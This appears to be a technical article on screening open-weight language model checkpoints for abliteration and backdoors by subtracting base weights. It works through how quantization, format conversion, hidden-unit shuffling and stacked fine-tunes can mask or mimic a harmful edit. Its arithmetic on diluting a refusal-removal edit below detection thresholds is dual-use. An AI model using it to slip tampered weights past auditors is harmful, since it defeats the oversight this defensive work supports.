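# Ordinary Model Changes That Mislead Weight-Difference Screening of Open Checkpoints

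## How a released model is screened by comparing its weights with its base

Weight-difference screening checks a published language model for harmful modification without running it. It applies to open-weight models, whose developers release the numbers that make up the model (its weights) for anyone to download. People alter these models and publish the results. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single model, Llama-2 7B, on the hosting site Hugging Face in July 2025. Many alterations are mundane, but others remove a model's safety training or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a chosen phrase or condition in the prompt. A screener who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the altered one and search the difference for signs of tampering. But harmless changes, such as compressing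 a model or teaching it Finnish, also alter the weights, and they can imitate a harmful edit, hide one, or make the subtraction meaningless.

Suppose a hosting platform receives a checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights, with its configuration and tokenizer files) that the uploader describes as a customer-service version of a well-known chat model with 8 billion weights. The platform has its own trusted copy of that chat model, the base model. It could run the upload on test prompts, but that takes computing time for each of thousands of uploads, and nobody at the platform knows which prompt would set off a backdoor. For this reason, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that hubs need a test that uses only the weights. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, asks the narrower question of whether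 someone has removed the model's ability to refuse. To screen the upload, the platform subtracts the base model's weights from the upload's and gets a couple of hundred grids of mostly tiny numbers, from which it must reach a yes or a no. Nonzero differences alone don't answer the question, because any fine-tune changes the weights, as Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) note about this situation in *SilentCall*.

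### What the weights are, and what people do to them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its embedding table has one row per token, and each row is a list of a few thousand numbers that represents the token inside the model. This list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens to the list, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block adds the result of a computation on the current token. The running total is usually called the residual stream, as in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The output layer, which also has one row per token, converts the final total into a score for every possible next token.

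Nearly all the weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Applying a matrix to a list of numbers produces weighted sums of that list. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, divide the matrices inside a layer into readers and writers. Readers take the residual stream as input and include attention's query, key and value matrices. Writers add their results to the residual stream, and each layer has only two, attention's output matrix and the MLP's down matrix.

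Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples and can slightly change every entry of every matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change. For a matrix with m rows and n columns and a chosen rank r, LoRA trains r(m + n) numbers instead of mn, typically 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the model's total according to *SpectralLoRA* (2026). The publisher can ship the thin matrices separately, as a LoRA adapter, or add their product to the original weights, which gives a file in the same form as any other full checkpoint.

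Quantization stores the weights on a coarse grid of values to save memory. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses a very simple version, which divides the largest absolute value in the matrix by 127 for 8 bits, or by 7 for 4 bits, to get a step size, then rounds every entry to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest entry is 1.0, the 4-bit step is about 0.143, and an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.143. Formats in everyday use are more elaborate, but they also round the weights. These formats matter in practice because people quickly repackage new releases as quantized files and, as Pallakonda and colleagues note, many local users run those copies rather than the originals.

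A merge combines the weights of several finished models without further training. The simplest merge averages them entry by entry. Continued pretraining trains a model further on its original task, predicting the next token in large amounts of text, usually to teach it a new language or specialist field.

### The weight difference in numbers

For each matrix, the weight difference is

ΔW = W(checkpoint) − W(base).

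Zhong and Raghunathan explain why the weight difference ΔW matters. For an input vector a, the altered matrix returns ΔW·a more than the base matrix would, so ΔW is the whole change in what that matrix computes. For a LoRA adapter, the product BA times a scaling factor serves as ΔW, and *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) treats the two cases alike.

Suppose a base matrix has the rows (1.0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and the same matrix in a checkpoint has the rows (1.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.9). Subtracting the base from the checkpoint gives ΔW, with the rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.1). The Frobenius norm measures the size of ΔW as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which here is √(0.09 + 0.01), or about 0.32.

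Size leaves out shape. For shape, screeners use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece consists of an input pattern, an output direction and a strength: the better the incoming numbers match the pattern, the harder the matrix pushes its output along that direction. The strengths are the singular values, largest first. In the example the first input number feeds the first output number with strength 0.3 and the second feeds the second with strength 0.1, so the singular values are 0.3 and 0.1. Their squares always add up to the squared Frobenius norm, which makes it possible to ask how much of the total belongs to the strongest piece. This is the top-direction share:

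E1 = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) = 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9.

E1 equals 1 when the whole change runs along a single direction, which makes ΔW a rank-one matrix. Its minimum for an n-by-n matrix is 1/n, when all directions are equally strong, so it can only range from 0.5 to 1 for a 2-by-2 matrix but can come very close to 0 for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Hurtado averages E1 over the writers in the middle third of a model's layers (and subtracts in the opposite order, which flips the signs in ΔW but doesn't change E1). Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues define a similar ratio without the squares. It gives 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, on the same ΔW, so a threshold set for one definition can't be used with the other.

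### Abliteration, an edit with a known shape

Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights, with no training at all. Arditi and colleagues run a chat model on harmful and on harmless instructions, average its internal activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the residual stream. Scaled to length one it gets the symbol r̂. They then change every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it can no longer add anything along r̂:

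W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W, and so ΔW = −r̂ (r̂ᵀ W).

The expression in brackets is a row of numbers, and r̂ is a column. A column times a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same row, so ΔW has rank one and E1 is exactly 1, whatever the original matrix contained. With the earlier base matrix and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the bracket is (0.76, 0.88), and ΔW has the rows (−0.456, −0.528) and (−0.608, −0.704). All four entries of the matrix have changed, but the lower row of ΔW is four thirds of the upper one.

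*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) describes a later version with an adjustable strength, which multiplies ΔW by a constant and so changes its Frobenius norm but not E1. It also cites findings that refusal may occupy several dimensions rather than one. Removing k perpendicular directions from a matrix produces a ΔW of rank at most k, with an E1 of at least 1/k, which is still extremely concentrated for a matrix with thousands of possible directions. A full fine-tune on thousands of varied examples would hardly ever produce a ΔW this concentrated, but a rank-one LoRA adapter always does, even if its training data is harmless, so screening could mistake it for abliteration.

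### Four kinds of screening score

The platform computes a screening score from ΔW and compares it with a threshold. Current scores measure the size of the difference, its concentration in a few directions, its alignment with known updates, or its effect on individual tokens. Each score relies on assumptions about the pair of checkpoints.

Size is the simplest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) divides the Frobenius norm by the square root of rows times columns, so that large and small matrices become comparable. The platform has to assume that it subtracted the right base, and that both files hold their numbers at the same precision. It also needs some idea of how far a harmless fine-tune would have moved, and this is the expensive part, because a higher learning rate or a longer run also makes ΔW larger. Pallakonda and colleagues get their yardstick by training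 a harmless twin with the suspect's own recipe, which works only for someone who knows the recipe. (They measure drift by comparing the distributions of values in the two matrices rather than by the Frobenius norm. A measure of that sort ignores the order of the entries.)

Concentration scores such as E1 assume that harmful edits are narrow and ordinary training is broad. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues justify this assumption for backdoors by arguing that a simple link from trigger to response tends to dominate the update. The assumption is reasonable, but a new behaviour need not have its own singular direction. The score also assumes that ΔW contains only one change and that the platform compares updates of the same kind. A LoRA update of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so its E1 cannot fall below 1/16, while the minimum for a full fine-tune of a large matrix is negligible.

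To measure alignment, the platform needs a reference set, a collection of fine-tunes of the same base whose training it knows. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train some checkpoints to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some on harmless chat, mathematics and code. They average the weight differences within each group, then combine the refusing and harmless averages equally into one non-harmful reference. For an unknown checkpoint, they find the mixture of the harmful and non-harmful references, with no negative amounts, that best reproduces its ΔW. The score is the harmful reference's share of that mixture. Suppose the harmful reference changed only the top-left entry of the small matrix and the non-harmful one only the bottom-right, each by 1. The best mixture for the example's ΔW would then contain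 0.3 of the harmful reference and 0.1 of the non-harmful one, for a score of 0.75. Doubling ΔW would leave the score unchanged, which is an advantage over plain size. But the score doesn't reflect how well the mixture fits, so a ΔW that has almost nothing in common with either reference can still score anywhere between 0 and 1.

Alignment also compares weights entry by entry, but across three sets instead of two. It therefore depends heavily on parameter correspondence, which means that an entry in one checkpoint plays the same role as the entry at the same position in another.

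The effect on tokens comes closest to showing what a weight change means. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the four strongest output directions of each writer's ΔW and pass them through the base model's output layer, which turns each direction into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. If someone has trained a model to bring up whales on a secret cue, "whale" should appear near the top of at least one list. The method requires the two models to have exactly the same architecture. It also assumes that a direction in the middle of the network means roughly what it would mean at the end. Later layers can rotate and mix directions, so the researchers correct for this with a matrix that they estimate from the base model. They score the method by the rank of a target word that they know in advance. An auditor doesn't have such a word and must read the lists or give them to another model to read.

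An ordinary change can mislead a score only through the matrices that the score covers. By default, Bao and colleagues compare only query and value matrices, which are readers. Abliteration, as described above, edits only writers and the embedding table, so on an otherwise unchanged model the ΔW used in their alignment score would be exactly zero. Conversely, a LoRA fine-tune of only the query and value matrices leaves every writer unchanged, so E1 over the writers becomes zero divided by zero.

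### Wrong verdicts, and how ordinary changes cause them

A false positive is a harmless checkpoint that the platform flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it passes. Each platform decides what counts as harmful, and some would not include every abliterated model. Moving the threshold for flagging reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set theirs using examples with known labels. When the two groups' scores do not overlap, they place the threshold a quarter of the way up from the highest harmless score to the lowest harmful one. If the harmless examples reach 0.2 and the harmful ones begin at 0.6, the threshold is 0.3. Because the threshold depends on the examples, a platform that calibrates only on plain fine-tunes cannot tell from them how merges will score.

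A missed backdoor can do more harm than a false positive because it can reach everyone who downloads the file. Hurtado treats a flag as a request for manual review, so a false positive takes up somebody's time but does not block a release.

A benign confounder is a change made for an ordinary purpose that raises, lowers or invalidates a screening score. It can add signal when the harmless change has the features the score is meant to detect, which is likely to produce a false positive. Hurtado applied safety training to an abliterated model until it refused again, and E1 was still 1.0. E1 detects that an edit is narrow but cannot distinguish removing refusals from restoring them. Merges also caused false alarms in the same audit.

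A confounder can also hide a harmful edit, which is still present in ΔW but obscured by a larger or broader change. Suppose that in the small example the 0.3 is the harmful part and the 0.1 comes from ordinary instruction training. If more of the same training raises the 0.1 to 0.3, the Frobenius norm grows from 0.32 to 0.42, E1 drops from 0.9 to 0.5 (the lowest value a 2-by-2 matrix allows), and the alignment score drops from 0.75 to 0.5. The same harmless change therefore moves the size score towards a false alarm and the other two towards a miss. Subtracting the wrong related model has a milder effect. When Hurtado compared an abliterated chat model with the earlier pretrained model instead of its true chat-tuned base, all the chat training entered ΔW and E1 fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect.

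A confounder can also make the subtraction meaningless. The hidden units inside an MLP have no natural order, so shuffling them leaves the model's outputs identical as long as the matrices before and after them follow the same shuffle. This function-preserving rewrite destroys parameter correspondence. If the small base matrix is a writer with two hidden units, swapping them exchanges its columns, and ΔW has the rows (−0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.6). Its Frobenius norm is 1.2 and its E1 is 1. The abliterated version of the same matrix had a norm of 1.16 and an E1 of 1, so these two numbers barely distinguish a pure relabelling from the removal of refusals. With thousands of shuffled units, the difference is no longer rank-one. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that ΔW then becomes large in every direction, which can hide a real edit. Subtraction stops with an error if the shapes don't match,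 as when someone adds tokens to the vocabulary and the embedding table gains rows, but a shuffled matrix of the right shape yields an ordinary-looking score.

Each of these problems needs different evidence. Algebra and the model's files can show whether a subtraction is meaningful, since the configuration gives the shapes and the conversion code shows whether a tool reorders or rescales anything. Buried signal can be studied first with arithmetic, because the weight differences of successive changes add up entry by entry, and then with controlled experiments in which someone makes a known harmful edit, applies the ordinary change on top, and scores the checkpoint before and after. For added signal, controlled training on harmless data can show that a given recipe raises a score. Only released checkpoints with known histories can show how often uploaders use such recipes, and therefore how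 many of a platform's flags will be wrong.

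## What arithmetic predicts about rounding and format conversion

Each storage format can represent only a fixed set of values, so a program that saves a model rounds every weight to one of them, usually the nearest. The rounding error is the stored weight minus the weight before rounding. When a platform subtracts the base model from an upload, the resulting ΔW includes this error as well as the uploader's changes. The size of the error depends on the spacing between the format's values. Neighbouring values differ by less than 1 percent of the weight in the 16-bit formats that developers mostly use for releases, but by about a third of a typical weight in a common 4-bit format.

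### The step size of a 16-bit weight

The two usual 16-bit formats, bf16 and fp16, store numbers in base-two scientific notation. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits give the power of two just below the number's size, and the remaining bits place the number between that power and the next. bf16 uses 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the position, while fp16 uses 5 and 10. Seven bits give 128 evenly spaced positions, so neighbouring bf16 values between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are 2^(e−7) apart, as Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. The same reasoning gives a spacing of 2^(e−10) for fp16.

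A weight of 0.02 is a reasonable example, since Miahi and Belilovsky found average absolute weights between 0.012 and 0.022 in five open models. It lies between 2^−6 (0.0156) and 2^−5 (0.0313), so e is −6 and the steps are

bf16: 2^−13 ≈ 0.000122

fp16: 2^−16 ≈ 0.000015.

The bf16 value nearest to 0.02 is 0.0200195. If fine-tuning adds 0.00005 to it, the result is still closer to 0.0200195 than to the next value up, so the file stores the old number and ΔW is zero at that entry. If fine-tuning adds 0.00007, the stored weight increases by a whole step and ΔW is 0.000122, almost twice the true change. In general, an update to a stored weight is lost to rounding when it is smaller than half a step. For weights near 0.02, half a step is 0.000061 in bf16 and 0.0000076 in fp16. Larger weights have larger steps, so a bf16 update of 0.00005 that is lost on a weight of 0.02 would still change a weight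 of 0.003.

Some kinds of training make changes this small. Miahi and Belilovsky studied reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a program rewards the correct ones. At their learning rate, the optimizer typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so a weight of 0.02 needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changes. Most training programs keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where these small movements can add up, but training directly in bf16 loses them. Even in a run with a master copy, more than 99 percent of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

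Over a whole run, many more weights change value. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints with the models they came from and found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. They argue that reinforcement learning favours certain regions of each matrix and that bf16 rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. A ΔW full of exact zeros can therefore come from a long and expensive training run, and a size score will miss part of what that run did.

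Rounding is less likely to erase an abliteration edit. If the refusal direction has no special relation to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with weights of typical size 0.02, removing it produces a ΔW with a Frobenius norm of about 0.02 × √4096, or 1.28. Even an edit of norm 1, spread over nearly 17 million entries, changes a typical entry by 1/4096, or about 0.00024. That is two bf16 steps at a weight of 0.02, so most of the edit survives rounding.

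### The direction of a conversion

Uploaders also convert between the two 16-bit formats without training anything. Converting from bf16 to fp16 preserves almost every weight exactly, because fp16 has three more mantissa bits. The exceptions are very large or very small weights. The largest value fp16 can hold is 65,504, far above any normal weight. The smallest gap between fp16 values is 2^−24, so fp16 begins to lose bf16 detail for weights below 2^−17 in magnitude, or about 0.0000076. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95 percent of weights were larger in magnitude than 0.0008, roughly a hundred times that limit.

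Converting from fp16 to bf16 drops fp16's three extra bits of precision. Only one in eight fp16 values near 0.02 is also a bf16 value, so the conversion changes about seven weights in eight if the original weights used all the available precision. A platform that compares the copy with the fp16 original will find changes nearly everywhere, even though nobody has trained the model. Converting from bf16 to fp16 gives a ΔW of zero within the exact range, so converting back to bf16 also changes nothing there. A round trip from fp16 through bf16 leaves the weights permanently less precise, although the file is again labeled fp16.

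The platform can remove this false alarm by converting its copy of the base to bf16 before subtracting. Unchanged weights then round to the same value in both models, so their difference is zero.

Zhu and colleagues show that a fixed tolerance fails for counting changed weights because the step between neighbouring values varies with the size of the weight. If any difference below 0.00001 is treated as zero, the bf16 weights 0.000001 and 0.000002 count as equal, although they are about 134 steps apart. They instead treat two weights as unchanged if they differ by at most 0.1 percent of the larger one, which for bf16 amounts to checking that the stored bits are identical. This rule does not work for fp16, where neighbouring values are always less than 0.1 percent apart, so the test would miss a change of one step.

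### How quantization rounds a group of weights

Quantization to 8 or 4 bits uses a much coarser grid. The simple version described earlier takes one step size for a whole matrix, so a single large weight makes the grid too coarse for all the others. Practical quantizers therefore divide the matrix into small groups with a step size each. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, apply the simple rule separately to each group of 64 neighbouring weights in a row. For b bits the step is

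s = largest absolute weight in the group / (2^(b−1) − 1).

A quantized file stores the step size s, also called the scale, once per group of weights, and stores each weight as a whole number of steps. To use a weight, a program multiplies that number by s.

A group whose largest weight is 0.05 might contain the weights 0.050, 0.020, −0.013 and 0.003. At 4 bits, the step s is 0.05/7, or 0.00714. Dividing the weights by s gives 7, 2.8, −1.82 and 0.42, which round to 7, 3, −2 and 0. Multiplying back gives 0.0500, 0.0214, −0.0143 and 0, so the smallest weight is lost. At 8 bits, the step is 0.05/127, or 0.00039, and the same weights become 0.0500, 0.0201, −0.0130 and 0.0031.

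Most other quantizers keep the scaling and change the grid or the rounding. *any4* (2025), which proposes a learned 4-bit grid, describes rounding as moving to the nearest value in the format, and those values need not be evenly spaced. NF4, a format common in fine-tuning, has sixteen values that are closer together near zero, where most weights are. GPTQ rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the errors so far. It uses sample text to decide which errors matter, so it can accept a larger error in the weights for a smaller one in the outputs. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) summarizes AWQ as a method that protects the most important weights and compresses the majority to 3 or 4 bits. AWQ does this by rescaling channels before it rounds, so a screener has to undo the rescaling before subtracting.

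GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, supports many quantization types. Some use one scale for each block of 32 weights. Others also add an offset to each block and compress the scales. One file often mixes several types, so the rounding error can differ between its matrices.

A 16-bit file may also contain 4-bit rounding error, because anyone can expand a quantized model back to 16 bits. The configuration file may not show this, but the weights do, because each group contains at most sixteen distinct values unless someone has since trained the model further or added an adapter.

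### How large the error is

When the step is small compared with the spread of the weights, a weight is about equally likely to fall anywhere between two rounding boundaries. The error e then lies anywhere from −s/2 to s/2 with equal probability, and its average square is

(1/s) ∫ e² de from −s/2 to s/2 = s²/12.

Taking the square root gives a typical error of s/√12, or 0.29 of a step. For the group above, this is 0.0021 at 4 bits and 0.00011 at 8 bits.

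Measurements agree well with this formula. In a small Qwen3 model, Khan and colleagues found signal-to-noise ratios of 19.1 decibels at 4 bits and 44.3 at 8 bits, or errors of about 11 percent and 0.6 percent of the size of the weights. These figures can be predicted from the largest weight in a group alone. If weights follow a bell curve, the largest of 64 is typically about 2.6 times their root-mean-square size. The 4-bit step is then 2.6/7 of the root-mean-square size, which gives a typical error of 10.7 percent. The same calculation for 8 bits gives 0.59 percent. Errors are similar in larger models and other 4-bit formats. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) reports weight errors of 10.5 to 11.9 percent in a model with 27 billion weights, using a floating-point 4-bit format with blocks of 16. An error of 0.002 on weights of typical size 0.02 is therefore realistic.

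### Quantizing one side or both

Write U for the change the uploader made, R for the rounding error in the upload, and R₀ for the rounding error that the base would have under the same quantizer. If the platform subtracts a full-precision base from a quantized upload, it gets

ΔW = U + R.

When the fine-tune is quantized and the base is in full precision, every entry of the weight difference includes the full rounding error, whether or not the uploader changed that weight. Subtracting a quantized base from a full-precision fine-tune instead gives U − R₀, which is just as bad for a size score. Liu and colleagues try this second arrangement for compression.

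If the platform quantizes its base with the same tool and settings, it gets

ΔW = U + R − R₀.

Where U is zero throughout a group, the two errors are identical and cancel exactly. A plain quantized copy of the base therefore gives a ΔW of zero, which eliminates the most common false alarm. Where the weights have changed, the errors cancel only partially. Suppose both sides use the same grid and an update u is smaller than the step s. If the old and new weights round to the same value, ΔW is zero. If a rounding boundary lies between them, ΔW is a whole step with the sign of u. This happens with probability |u|/s, so the average ΔW is exactly u. The mean squared error is s|u| − u².

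Quantizing the base reduces noise when this is below s²/12, which holds for updates smaller than about 9 percent of a step. For larger updates, the two-sided difference can be noisier. When updates are much larger than a step, the two errors become practically unrelated, which doubles the average squared error to s²/6. The errors also become unrelated if the platform guesses the wrong group size or quantizer. With GPTQ, the platform also needs the same sample text. Even with the right settings, changing the largest weight in a group changes s, which shifts the grid for the other 63 weights.

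For the two-sided case, *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) defines a measure that projects the difference between the two quantized models onto the original difference and divides by that original difference's squared norm. By the argument above, this ratio should stay near 1 for simple rounding on a common grid, even if the noise changes the Frobenius norm or E1. Experiments are needed to show how closely real quantizers follow this prediction.

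### A rank-one edit under 4-bit noise

Suppose that someone makes a rank-one edit of norm 1 to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and then quantizes it to 4 bits, with an independent error of 0.002 per entry. The platform subtracts the full-precision base. The rounding error has a Frobenius norm of

0.002 × √(4096 × 4096) = 0.002 × 4096 ≈ 8.2,

and since the edit and the error are unrelated, their squares add: 1 + 67.1 = 68.1, for a total norm of 8.25. A size score that expects a norm near 1 sees a change eight times too large. It would raise the same alarm over a clean quantized copy, whose norm is 8.19. The edit accounts for less than 1 percent of the total norm, so no practical threshold on size could separate the two files.

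E1 errs the opposite way. Before quantization, all of ΔW lies in one direction and E1 is 1. Afterwards, the strongest direction has a squared singular value of about 1.03 out of a total of 68.1, so E1 is 0.015. A platform that set its threshold using unquantized abliterated models, with E1 near 1, will pass this quantized one.

Quantizing both sides improves the size score, because the clean copy now scores zero. The edit is still hard to recognize. An error of 0.002 corresponds to a step of 0.0069. If, for simplicity, every entry of the edit has the same size, 0.00024, the edit pushes about 3.5 percent of the weights across a rounding boundary. ΔW is zero except at those weights, where each jump is 28 times larger than the true change. Its norm is 5.3 and its E1 is about 0.036, which is nothing like the E1 of a rank-one edit.

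The table gives the one-sided result for the same edit in four formats, assuming weights near 0.02, edit entries of varying size, and a largest weight of 0.05 in each group.

| Format | Step | Typical error per entry | Norm of the error | E1 after rounding | Largest singular value of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 0.000015 | 0.000004 | 0.02 | above 0.99 | 0.0006 |
| bf16 | 0.00012 | 0.000035 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.0045 |
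| 8-bit | 0.00039 | 0.00011 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.015 |
| 4-bit | 0.0071 | 0.002 | 8.2 | 0.015 | 0.26 |

Storage in 16 bits barely affects an edit of this size. Even 8-bit quantization leaves E1 at 0.82, higher than the 0.77 that Hurtado measured after subtracting the wrong base. Rounding becomes a problem somewhere between 8 and 4 bits.

### Why the edit still stands out

The last column of the table gives a reason to keep screening 4-bit files. The edit has a singular value of about 1, while the largest singular value of the noise is only 0.26. This gap is not visible in E1 because E1 divides by the sum over all 4,096 directions, and the noise adds a little to each.

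Independent errors are weak along any one direction because they mostly cancel. If someone picks an input pattern and an output direction of length one before seeing the noise, the noise typically contributes only 0.002 along them. The singular value decomposition searches for the best-matching pair after the fact, and so finds more. For a large square matrix with n rows and independent errors of typical size σ, the standard result is that this search cannot get much beyond

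2σ√n = 2 × 0.002 × 64 = 0.256.

This limit is the noise edge. It grows with √n, while the Frobenius norm of the noise grows with n. In larger matrices, noise therefore dominates the norm long before it produces a strong single direction.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove what happens when one adds a few strong directions to a large random matrix. Below a critical strength, the added direction disappears among the noise and the largest singular value stays at the edge. Above it, a separate singular value emerges. The critical strength depends on how the singular values of the noise are distributed. For a square matrix with independent errors of equal size, their general formula reduces to simple expressions. The critical strength is σ√n, or 0.128 here, and an edit of strength θ above it produces a top singular value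 of

θ + nσ²/θ = 1 + 0.016 ≈ 1.016,

four times the noise edge. The squared cosine between the recovered direction and the true one is 1 − nσ²/θ², or 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A platform could therefore do more than notice the edit. It could recover the edited direction almost intact and, for example, pass it through the output layer as Petrowitsch and colleagues do.

Whether a change exceeds the noise edge of 0.128 depends on how widely it is spread as well as on its norm. A harmless fine-tune of norm 1 spread evenly over 100 directions has singular values of 0.1, all below the edge. Real full fine-tunes also spread widely, but less evenly. Liu and colleagues found that the difference between Llama 2-7B and its chat fine-tune Vicuna was fairly high-rank in a matrix of this size. Some of its directions may still exceed the edge, and a harmless rank-one LoRA adapter of norm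 1 certainly would, since its only nonzero singular value is 1. A singular value above the edge shows that ΔW contains something other than rounding error, but the platform still has to find out what it is.

To compare the top singular value with the noise edge, the platform needs only an estimate of σ, which it can get from the step sizes stored in the quantized file. It could instead recalibrate E1. Noise alone gives an E1 of about 4/n, or 0.001, so a score of 0.015 is tiny for an unquantized file but fifteen times higher than pure 4-bit noise would produce.

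Independent noise should affect the alignment score of Bao and colleagues less, even without correction. It adds only about 0.002 to the projection of ΔW onto a reference of norm 1, so it hardly changes the estimated mixture.

### When rounding error has structure

These predictions treat rounding error as independent noise, which isn't strictly correct. As Khan and colleagues point out, the error is a deterministic function of the weights, and at 4 bits about 16 percent of the weights become exactly zero. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's result also requires the added directions to be independent of the noise, but abliteration computes its edit from the same weights that determine the rounding error.

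One of Khan and colleagues' measurements suggests that, overall, the rounding error depends only slightly on the weights. Adding unrelated noise to a matrix increases the sum of its squared entries, on average, by the sum of the noise's squared entries. Gaussian noise of the same size as the 4-bit rounding error raised the matrix's sum to 1.0123 times the original, and actual rounding raised it to 1.0131 times. These results are close enough to show that the error has almost no overall correlation with the weights, but a correlation summed over the whole model could miss patterns in particular rows or columns.

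Small patterns of that kind could make a clean quantized file appear to contain an edit. Xia, Pang and Deng (2025), in *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated*, model the weight error in vision transformers as Gaussian, with a separate and generally nonzero average for each channel. If each row of the example matrix had its own average error, typically 0.0001 in size, these averages would form a rank-one matrix of norm 0.0001 × 4096, or 0.41. That is above the noise edge, although the bias is only 5 percent of the typical error. Plain rounding on a symmetric grid should produce less bias, but quantizers with offsets may not.

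Unequal step sizes can also make rounding error look like an edit. If every group in one row contains a weight ten times larger than usual, the step sizes and errors in that row are ten times larger too. The errors in that row alone then have a norm of 0.02 × 64, or 1.28, so the error matrix has a singular value of at least 1.28, which is larger than the edit's 1.016. The independence assumption is weakest for GPTQ, which many uploaders use, because its corrections link the errors of different columns.

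Behavioural evidence also shows that rounding error is more than generic noise. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) finds that 4-bit rounding shifts a model's refusals in a direction that depends on the specific error, and that reversing the error's sign reverses the estimated shift. An error spread thinly over thousands of directions could still have this effect, so the finding doesn't refute the noise-edge calculation. However, it does mean that a random-looking spectrum isn't enough reason to dismiss rounding as harmless.

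If a suspect upload was quantized with a known tool, the platform can quantize its own base with the same tool and compute R₀ directly, which removes much of the guesswork. The largest singular value of R₀ then replaces the theoretical 0.256 and reflects any row bias, uneven steps or linked columns that the tool produces on those weights. This works best when the upload's weights are still close to the base's, because both then have nearly the same outliers and step sizes.

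## How training stages and merges add up in one weight difference

Rounding adds one unwanted term to ΔW, and each further round of training adds another. A chat model on a hosting site may have gone through instruction training, then training in a new language, then preference tuning, perhaps by three different uploaders. If W₀ is the base matrix and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the versions saved after each stage, then

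ΔW = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂).

The intermediate versions cancel, so the platform can compute the total difference without them. It would need them to split the total into stages, and the total doesn't show the order of the stages.

The sum is meaningful only if each parameter keeps the same role in every checkpoint. Training could shuffle the network's hidden units and break this correspondence. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) proves that this almost never happens in vision transformers trained with the AdamW optimizer when the checkpoints share a starting point. The paper treats quantization-aware training, in which a model trains with simulated rounding, as another weight change that people can add to or subtract from a checkpoint.

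In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction of the idea that the weight changes from each training stage add up. They trained models on exam questions, then on general chat, then on medical questions, and saved a checkpoint after each stage. The weight differences from the last checkpoint to the base and to the first checkpoint both undo the second and third stages, so their directions should overlap. At the first checkpoint, the difference to the base shares no stage with the differences to the later checkpoints. The average overlap should therefore grow along the chain of checkpoints, and it did in all five chains.

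### The share that belongs to one stage

Write H for the change made by the harmful stage and B for the change made by all the others. The squared Frobenius norm of their sum is

‖H + B‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖B‖² + 2⟨H, B⟩,

where ⟨H, B⟩ is the inner product: multiply the entries of H and B at each position, then add up the products. Let r be the size of B relative to H, or ‖B‖/‖H‖, and let c be the cosine between them, ⟨H, B⟩/(‖H‖‖B‖), which runs from −1 for opposite changes to 1 for changes in the same direction. The squared size of the harmful stage, as a fraction of the total, is

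‖H‖² / ‖ΔW‖² = 1 / (1 + r² + 2rc).

When two training stages change a matrix in orthogonal directions, the cosine c between the changes is 0, and the first change accounts for 1/(1 + r²) of the squared norm of ΔW, where r is the norm of the second change divided by that of the first. Suppose someone abliterates a model with an edit of norm 1 in one matrix, and someone else then trains it on harmless data, which adds an orthogonal change of norm 3 to the same matrix. The harmful edit now accounts for 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, of the squared norm. The norm of ΔW rises from 1 to √10, about 3.16.

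Two updates can differ in size by much more than a factor of three. Li and colleagues compared fine-tunes of the same base in 16 model families, and their figures imply that the larger update was at least 45 times the size of the smaller in about a fifth of the pairs. If one checkpoint combined two such updates and the smaller was harmful, the harmful update's share would be about 0.0005.

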